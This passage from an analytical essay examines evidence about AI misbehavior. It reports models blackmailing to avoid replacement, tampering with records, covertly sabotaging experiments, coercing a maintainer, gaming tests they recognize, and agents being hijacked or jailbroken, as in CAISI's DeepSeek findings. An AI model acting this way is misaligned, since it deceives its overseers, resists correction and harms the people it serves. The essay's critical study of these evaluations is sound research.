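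The criticisms about anecdotes and missing controls apply less to the blackmail study, which reported rates for 16 models and included a control in which the researchers removed the threats. Summerfield and colleagues raise a stronger objection to how the result is interpreted. They note that the study's supplementary materials describe how the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the study shows models can produce such behavior but is little evidence of their propensity to do so or of how common it would be in real use. A fairer test of self-preservation would include a version with the same pressure and equally heavy hints, but pointing to a harmless action. If models took whichever action the emails pointed to, the result would show that they were following the plot rather than trying to preserve themselves.

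### What a stress test is for

Defenders of the blackmail study reply that a stress test is meant to find possible failures, and that its failure rate shouldn't be read as how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. A crash test, similarly, doesn't estimate how often people drive into walls. Anthropic had trained its models not to harm people, and even one case of a model doing harm, however strange the situation, refutes the claim that this training had made such behavior impossible. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) accept that searching for a bad result can show that safeguards can fail, but not that it can show why they failed.

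This reply works as long as the conclusion stays modest. But the blackmail study lacked the fixed standard that crash tests have. A safety agency sets the crash speed in advance to represent realistic collisions, and uses it for every car. Without such a standard, a scenario writer can keep increasing the pressure until the model fails.

Some newer stress tests put the model under less pressure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a startup founder who asks an AI agent on his laptop to help him close the company. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000, and he eventually asks the agent to remove the line that records the payment. Nothing threatens the model, and it can refuse. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for the tampering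 rate is 84% to 100% for DeepSeek V4 and 0% to 16% for Sonnet 4.6. Users might well make such requests, so these results are better evidence of a practical danger than the blackmail rates were, but they don't establish how often such requests would occur.

At least one real incident now resembles the blackmail scenario. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The incident shows that coercion by an agent can happen outside a laboratory, but without a count of comparable agents, it doesn't show how often.

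### Three kinds of evidence

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers declare which of three kinds of claim their evidence supports. Behavioral evidence shows how often a behavior occurs in a stated setting, according to a stated judge. Functional evidence shows that the behavior has harmful effects in a plausible deployment, and that these effects persist when the wording, users and settings change. Showing that a behavior misleads people normally requires a study with human participants. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, and researchers obtain it by changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations. The cause can be the model's training, a feature of the prompt or something inside the model.

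A study can provide causal evidence without functional evidence. The blackmail study provides strong behavioral evidence and some causal evidence that threats and conflicts in the prompt affect the models' behavior, but it doesn't establish harmful effects in a plausible deployment or show that the models had a goal of preserving themselves. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model or disclosing a fault. Functional evidence makes a stronger case for restricting the model's use, and causal-mechanistic evidence is appropriate when a developer has to show that a system will stay safe under new conditions.

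One objection is that demanding better evidence can delay action on a serious danger, as it did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer that officials may sometimes have to act on weak evidence, but that researchers shouldn't describe it as strong.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test case in which the suspected behavior or cause is absent, so a sound method should find nothing. Gupta and colleagues ran negative controls on two probes, tools that use a model's internal activity to detect deception. The probes often flagged honest examples that looked deceptive, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a dishonest line.

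Another of their controls concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are unusual but harmless, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. If training on harmful examples produced a 6% rate with the same model and judge, the harmful content would probably explain very little of it. The misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored, ranging from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and cutoffs.

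Lynch and colleagues used a controlled comparison to study the models acting as judges. They gave these models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied, so the right answer was always no. When the prompt said that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to make such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed the consequences of the labels, the error rate was 3.3%. Since the transcripts and the right answer stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused nearly all of the difference.

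This result shows how convincing a simple contrast can be. It is also a reason for caution when an adverse finding relies on an automated judge. The judge's prompt should not reveal what will happen to the model under test. Lynch and colleagues found much smaller effects in other companies' models, but the comparison between companies isn't fair because they chose topics on which Claude models tend to have strong reactions.

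### How the literature scored

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies that bear on whether people could lose control of AI systems. They assessed construct validity (whether a test measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property) and external validity (whether the results hold outside the experiment). Three of the researchers rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each kind of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

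A study with any insufficient rating counted as "speculative". If most of its ratings were doubtful, the property was labeled "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the results supported it. If most were reasonable, the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

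Some studies addressed more than one property, so there were 25 judgments. Sixteen were weakly plausible, four weakly implausible and four speculative. The remaining judgment, the only one rated "highly", was for a negative result, in which models failed tests of situational awareness (knowledge of themselves and their circumstances). The blackmail study was judged weakly plausible evidence for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Its best rating was for construct validity as a test of agency, and all its other ratings were doubtful. None of the 25 judgments included a reasonable rating for external validity.

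Uuk and colleagues combined the studies and judged six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged situational awareness weakly implausible, and they called autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running) speculative because the two studies gave conflicting results.

The review has limits. The raters chose studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results, and they could see AI-generated notes on each study's weaknesses, so their ratings weren't fully independent. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the verdict on situational awareness describes models that are now well out of date. That verdict also depended on how strictly the raters scored. Still, Uuk and colleagues make a good point about external validity. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous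 behaviors may be irresponsible, so a rule that required one could never lead to a finding that a model exhibits them.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most thorough attempt to answer the criticisms also came from AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues systematically varied features of a situation to see how they change the rate of "unsanctioned behavior", their term for actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. In this respect, their method resembles the account of propensity by Voudouris and colleagues.

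The researchers built 11 environments, each with an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an assistant picks out the messages a chief executive needs to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant misbehaves if it fails to send it. With a few exceptions, the researchers could change 12 features of each environment independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent calculating how to reach its goals. These were a stated goal, a conflict with people's goals, a threat to the AI, human review of its actions, whether misbehaving would work, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

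They then set the features at random and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Because the features varied independently, a threat appeared about as often with human review as without it, and the analysis could separate their effects. It used logistic regression, in which

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))).

Here b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature at its current setting. A feature multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(c). The researchers preferred odds to percentage points because an increase from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behavior than one from 50% to 54%. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

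The main difficulty was that the first versions of the environments usually produced no violations. Researchers had to modify the environments to get some, which creates a risk of circular analysis, where researchers keep a feature in place while searching for a result and then credit that feature with the result. Suppose a tester tries 50 versions of a story that includes a threat, running each 20 times, and the true violation rate is always 5%, with or without the threat. The version with the most violations will probably show at least four, or 20%. If the tester then deletes the threat and runs that version another 20 times, the expected number is one. The threat, which had no effect, will seem to have quadrupled the rate.

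Fresh runs of both versions would remove this error, but wording that the tester has tuned around a threat may still work badly without it. This may have affected the blackmail study, whose researchers also adjusted the scenario to bring out the behavior. The drop from 96% to almost nothing is too large to be chance, but tuning might explain part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each change on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, and keeping changes that raised the average rate. They also registered their main questions before the analysis.

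Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the variation explained by the 12 features, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most models. The largest effects came from stated goals, conflicts between goals, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a conflict between goals had a clear effect on a model in an environment, it raised the violation rate in 92% of cases. This consistency is good evidence of a general tendency across stories.

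Other results don't fit well with calculated scheming. The models' behavior changed little with the chance that misbehavior would succeed or with whether humans reviewed their actions. The researchers take the small effect of the chance of success as some evidence that models respond more to prominent elements of the story than to consequences, though they had described that chance less conspicuously than the threats and conflicts. More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals, but the overall importance of strategic features showed no clear trend with capability.

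Even the effect of conflict may have an innocent explanation in some cases. In the chip-purchase environment, the newest Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as a violation because time was short. Järviniemi and colleagues also concede that their precautions don't make the environments realistic. The study is strong evidence about what changes behavior in tests of this kind, but it doesn't show how often deployed models commit violations.

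### Reporting how hard the tester pushed

A single violation rate from a contrived scenario doesn't show how much effort the tester put into eliciting the violations. A curve of the violation rate against the pressure applied is more informative. The table gives hypothetical results for two assistants in a test where each can suppress a message that its employer needs to see. Each row adds to the pressure in the row above.

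| Pressure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Its instructions conflict with the company's plans | 0.3% | 6% |
| The company is about to replace it | 2% | 31% |
| Nobody will answer its objections | 90% | 92% |

The assistants would seem equally safe to someone who saw only the first row, and equally dangerous to someone who saw only the last. The middle rows show that B fails under conditions that a real company might create by accident. The tester should choose the steps before seeing any results and report the number of runs at each step, because otherwise the tester could pick steps that produce a preferred result.

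Pressure can also come from altering how the model generates text. In Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, this takes the form of an extension to BLOOM, a tool that turns a description of a behavior into test conversations and has a judge score the replies from 0 to 10. Their extension revises the simulated user's strategy after each round. It also calculates two sets of probabilities for every next token, one from the model as it is and one from the same model with a prompt that encourages the behavior. The software then draws the token from a mixture whose score for each candidate is

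log p(normal) + β · log p(encouraged).

At β = 0 the method is ordinary sampling, and raising β pushes the model harder toward the behavior. A pressure curve plots the behavior score against β. After each run, the tester can check how probable the reply would have been under the unmodified model. If it was about as probable as the model's normal replies, users might plausibly receive a reply like it.

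In the main example, encouragement of self-harm by the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the average behavior score rose from 51% of the maximum to 100%. The unmodified model gave the tokens in the steered replies an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for ordinary sampling, so the steered replies were not gibberish that the model would never have written. These averages are useful only in comparison with normal replies. They don't measure the probability of a whole reply, which is tiny for any long text, harmless or harmful.

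A high score after steering also doesn't show how often the model breaks the rule. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one steered reply, and the number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behavior. For Qwen3.5-4B, political bias took 63 samples and self-harm encouragement took 898, although steering had raised their scores by similar amounts. A finding therefore needs both the steered example, which shows what the failure looks like, and a count from ordinary sampling. The method has so far been tried only on small models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. It also requires token probabilities, as the extraction tests on books do.

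### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured violation rate will be too low. The best evidence of this comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

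The perfect score therefore probably made the model look better behaved than it is. But 7% isn't the rate to expect in real use, because the scenario was still contrived and interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb its behavior in other ways. A useful negative control would be to suppress an unrelated representation just as strongly and check that the rate stays at zero.

Recognizing the test can also inflate the measured rate of the behavior, if the model treats the test as fiction and plays the villain. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to the model continuing a dramatic story. Their results are only indirect evidence of this effect, because a model can continue a familiar kind of story without recognizing that it is in a test.

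Lynch and colleagues found a suggestive but inconclusive pattern in another scenario, in which a research agent can secretly sabotage an experiment it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12 of the 20, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is about 8 percentage points (95% interval roughly −36 to +53), so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

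Sorting runs by what the model writes is imperfect because a model may detect that it is in a test without mentioning it, and some developers provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, or none. When researchers ask models whether a transcript comes from a test, the models do better than chance. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that recognizing a test in someone else's transcript doesn't show that a model recognizes its own situation.

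It is also hard to predict which details will make a model suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues applied their regression to the three Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned being tested more often than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Blatant threats and conflicts, which they had expected to be the main clues, at most doubled the odds that a model would mention a test. Human review and the chance of success affected those odds about as much, though they had hardly affected misbehavior. Removing the most theatrical parts of a scenario may therefore not be enough to make it convincing.

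Evaluation awareness makes comparisons between models especially risky, because one model may recognize a scenario as a test while another doesn't. Developing a scenario against particular models also biases the comparison. Ten of the twelve models never covertly sabotaged the experiment in the sabotage scenario, but Lynch and colleagues had developed it mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they had searched for scenarios using another model, they might have found one in which that model failed. They warn against ranking models by these results and call for fixed, shared scenarios that don't favor any developer.

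## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek: comparison and reproducibility

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat Chinese state narratives. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and others CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

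NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the adverse findings. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American frontier models to be hijacked, meaning that they followed malicious instructions an outsider had planted in something they read, such as an email. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

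NIST's summary omits the number of prompts, the number of attempts and the margins of error. This hardly matters for the jailbreak result, because even if CAISI had tried only 50 requests on each side, the 95% intervals would be about 84% to 98% for DeepSeek and 3% to 19% for the American models. The two findings that NIST gives only as ratios are much harder to interpret without this information.

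### What a ratio hides

"Twelve times as likely" could mean hijacking rates of 6% and 0.5%, or of 60% and 5%. A buyer who accepts a rate of at most 1% could use the safer model in the first case and neither in the second.

Press accounts of the full study give some of the absolute rates. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek agent tried to send a user's login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none. The second comparison has no ratio because the American rate is zero, so an overall ratio makes sense only if the tester averages the rates across tasks before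 dividing. DeepSeek's rates are high enough to worry a buyer however often the American models do the same.

A ratio can also be very uncertain when it rests on a few events. If attacks succeed a times in n attempts on one model and b times in n on another, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio b/a is

(b/a) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n)).

If two models are each tested with 200 attempts, and 1 attempt succeeds on the first model and 12 on the second, the ratio is 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 91. If 10 and 120 attempts succeed, the ratio is still 12, but the interval is about 6.5 to 22. A report should therefore give both counts so that readers can calculate the ratio and its uncertainty.

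### The choice of comparators

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models, objects that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He argues that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones, whatever country they come from. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would help show how much of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is due to DeepSeek being open and how much is specific to DeepSeek.

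Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. That might show whether DeepSeek is repeating other developers' early mistakes, but it wouldn't help someone choosing a model today. NIST used DeepSeek's most secure model for its headline figures, which favored DeepSeek and makes those findings stronger.

The comparison also depends on whether the tester runs the weights or uses a hosted service. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The hosted services for those two models may add filters that reduce the measured rate of violations.

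CAISI discloses this difference in a later report on a model from another Chinese company, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the security tests, CAISI used the American models with their public safeguards and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no extra safeguards. It warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a subscription to an American service and an unprotected installation of a Chinese model. But it can't show which trained network is safer, because only the American models had filters. A tester could separate the effects of training and filtering by putting the same filter in front of every model.

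Testing the weights can also miss censorship. The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's hosted chatbot about Taiwan in English and received a detailed 662-word answer. Seconds later, the chatbot deleted it and suggested talking about something else. A test of the weights would have recorded the answer but not the deletion. But because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause of the party narratives it found.

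### English and Chinese

According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% of its answers in English. The American models' rates were 2% to 3%. V3.1's rate was thus about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese, so an English-speaking office that relied on the headline figure of four would overestimate the difference it was likely to see. The English gap could also be due to chance if the test was small. With 200 independent answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 5% and 2.5% runs from about −1.2 to +6.2 percentage points.

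The pattern is stronger in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In December 2025, CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Kimi's 26% is not directly comparable to V3.1's 12%, because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions in the meantime. CAISI handled this correctly by also running R1-0528 on the new set, and that model scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

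Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), working outside the US government, also studied the effect of language. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, they put the same 1,200 questions to R1 and an OpenAI model in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. Because the questions are the same, differences in subject can't explain a difference between languages. But the 7,200 answers amount to one for each combination of question, language and model, so they don't show how much an answer varies between runs.

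CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked models about politics in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The share of answers with significant party framing was 24% in English and more than doubled when the language changed. Several groups using different questions have now found the same general effect, which supports CAISI's finding better than a more precise estimate from its own questions would. None of them can confirm the factor of four, because it depends on which narratives CAISI selected.

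### The same prompts or the same effort

Giving every model the same attacks can still be an unequal test, because an attack may work better on the model it was developed for. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop attacks for this model, and the success rate rose to 81% on tasks they had held back.

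The model would therefore have seemed fairly safe to one tester and very unsafe to another. If American developers had trained their models to resist well-known jailbreaks and DeepSeek had not, testing them all with one of those jailbreaks would exaggerate the difference in how well they resist a new attack. A fairer procedure gives testers the same time and computing budget to search for weaknesses in each model.

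CAISI came closer to this with GLM-5.2. For each model, it used one set of cases to choose the most successful of 31 public hijacking attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. Using separate sets avoids the circular selection that can distort contrived scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and plotted the success rate against the number of candidate attacks tried. GLM-5.2 took more attempts to hijack than the other open models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. The public attacks alone could not have shown the American models' lead, because their success rate against GLM-5.2 was already zero.

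Other evidence suggests that some models are more robust, not just better prepared for familiar attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to also work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. There would be no reason to expect this asymmetry if success depended only on how well an attack suited a particular model.

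Evaluation awareness may also have widened the measured gap. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. If the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation recognized the simulations more often and behaved better as a result, part of their advantage would disappear in real use. This could affect the hijacking result, but it is a less convincing explanation for a gap as wide as 94% against 8% on openly malicious requests.

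### One attempt or a determined attacker

CAISI's January 2025 study also found that repeating attacks raised their measured success rate. It used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt, and 80% of the time when CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

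If every attack had a 57% chance of success on every attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. About a fifth never did, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between attacks. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, therefore gives too high a figure when p is an average over attacks of unequal strength. Testers should repeat the attacks instead of calculating the result from a single average.

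Repeating attempts also changes how models compare. The table shows two hypothetical models with hijacking rates of 0.5% and 6% per attempt, assuming the rates stay constant and attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Safer model hijacked at least once | Riskier model hijacked at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6% | 12 |
| 25 | 12% | 79% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 39% | 99.8% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

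The ratio shrinks from 12 to 1 as the number of attempts grows, although neither model has changed. A tester who made one attempt would report a large difference, and one who made a thousand would report none. The safer model still takes more effort to attack, since the first success takes 200 attempts on average, compared with about 17 on the riskier one. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyze, participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so only the rates could help a buyer choose.

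The right unit depends on how the harm would happen. If a criminal sends one malicious email to each of a million agents, the rate per attempt predicts the number of victims. If the criminal can keep emailing one agent until something works, the chance of at least one success is more relevant. The operator can reduce that chance by blocking senders after a few suspicious messages, but that safeguard belongs to the system, not the model. Most people who receive political narratives are not trying to elicit them, so the unit for that finding should be one answer to an ordinary question.

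### Running the test again

A finding is reproducible if another party, with the same model version and procedure, gets the same result within sampling error. Suppose CAISI's 94% came from 200 requests, and a second laboratory gets 90% from another 200. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about five points, so the results are consistent. If the second laboratory got 75%, they would have to compare their model files, settings, prompts and scoring until they found the cause.

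The second laboratory therefore needs all of these, including the exact version of any automated judge. Open weights solve the hardest part of the problem, because anyone with enough computing power can run R1-0528 years from now, even if DeepSeek disappears. But OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw their hosted models, and outsiders could then no longer check the American figure of 8%. They could still confirm that R1-0528 complies with 94% of the requests, but not that this is 12 times the American rate. If a finding could lead to a lawsuit or a ban, the developer should have to preserve the tested version and give an independent laboratory access to it.

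Even with open weights, small choices can affect the result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced scores that Z.ai had published for two public benchmarks. This rules out some gross errors, but matching scores on science and mathematics questions don't show that the security tests were sound.

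NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results. As ExecutiveGov explains, the paper distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A laboratory that reruns CAISI's prompts can confirm a rate on those prompts, but it needs new prompts of the same kind to confirm that the rate holds more widely.

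The models that Keller and colleagues favor can separate variation between questions from other variation, and estimate how hard each question is. CAISI uses a related method to combine capability scores. It gives each AI model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

P(success) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function. This lets it compare models that attempted different tasks. The uncertainty still depends on the evidence. When CAISI and its British counterpart examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, the hosting arrangements limited what they could run. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore gives it a wider interval than other models, because its score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

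Official guidance is less developed for attacks than for ordinary tests. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, an international network of government evaluators published a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026). It leaves out adversarial testing, automated refusal tests and the interpretation of results, which the hijacking and jailbreak findings against DeepSeek depend on.

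### Keeping the questions secret

Hartford complains that nobody can reproduce or verify results from CAISI's private benchmarks. CAISI released the code for its January 2025 hijacking tests, but its newer hijacking test and the harmful requests it uses to test safeguards are private.

There are good reasons to keep test items secret. A developer can train a model on published items, as the near-perfect blackmail score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Models can also look up the answers during a test. In November 2025, CAISI reported that GPT-5 had solved security challenges by finding solutions online three times, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. It found no such case among the DeepSeek models it checked, so the cheating slightly favored the American models on this test.

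Private tests can also reveal when a developer has chosen public benchmarks that flatter its model. DeepSeek reported scores for its V4 Pro model that were about level with those of American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek may just have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that it trained on the public questions.

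In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests models on data kept from their developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside researchers can contribute the data, which gives people outside the government some say in what the tests contain.

An agency should disclose more about an adverse finding than about a ranking, because somebody has to be able to contest the finding. It could disclose its method and give the developer the prompts behind the finding, as GSA could in its tests for slant. It could also publish its scoring code and a random sample of the prompts, and give the full set to an independent laboratory to rerun the test and report whether the result holds. The agency would have to pay to replace the prompts it disclosed, but if it never disclosed any, everyone else would have to take its findings on trust.

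### The government's interest in the result

Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". The US government did have an interest in the outcome. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

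CAISI says it evaluated DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Its assignment includes assessing the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems, the spread of foreign systems, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that may come with them. This is a legitimate reason for a government to test DeepSeek, but it means politicians chose the target.

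Political interest is a good reason to check a measurement, but it doesn't show that the measurement is wrong. It could easily have influenced which narratives CAISI tested and which figures NIST put in its announcement, but it is much less likely to explain the difference between 94% and 8%. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to lower spending on safety. That may explain the difference, but a buyer would still be getting a model that is easier to jailbreak.

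He makes a better point about political bias. CAISI looked for Chinese state narratives but not American ones, so its result doesn't show that the American models are neutral. He is also right that the evaluation did not find spyware or hidden code in DeepSeek's weights, although NIST doesn't claim in its summary that it did.

Some of CAISI's later results were favorable to Chinese developers. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 attempted all ten tasks to develop software exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These mixed results make it less likely that CAISI decides its findings in advance. They are also a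 reason not to generalize from DeepSeek's 2025 models to Chinese models as a whole.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behavior of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is possible and may justify more testing. But a clean test result is not evidence of a hidden fault. Anyone who alleges one needs positive evidence, such as a trigger phrase that reliably changes the model's behavior and that other laboratories can try on the same weights.

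## Hiring software and disparate-impact law: proof from unequal outcomes

CAISI compared different models' answers to the same prompts, while discrimination law often compares how a single procedure treated different groups of people. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Over half a century, courts have developed rules on how large the difference must be, who has to explain it and which explanations are good enough. Job applicants are now relying on those rules in a suit against Workday, whose software helps employers sort applications.

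### Three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

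Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, explains that a claim now has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

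This is burden shifting, in which one side proves certain facts and the other must then answer them or lose the point. Some courts do something similar in cases about defective products. Burden shifting suits hiring because the employer knows why it uses a test and how well the test works, while a rejected applicant usually knows neither.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove that specific hiring practices caused a disparate impact. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court refused to infer a disparate impact from that contrast alone, since many innocent causes could have produced it. Congress overrode part of the decision in 1991 by making the employer prove business necessity, but plaintiffs must still show that a specific practice caused the disparity. If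 the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, however, the 1991 law lets the plaintiff treat the whole process as one practice. A neural network that combines thousands of details of a résumé into one score is an obvious candidate for this exception.

### Two measures that can disagree

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. The rule measures the size of a difference but not the probability that chance produced it.

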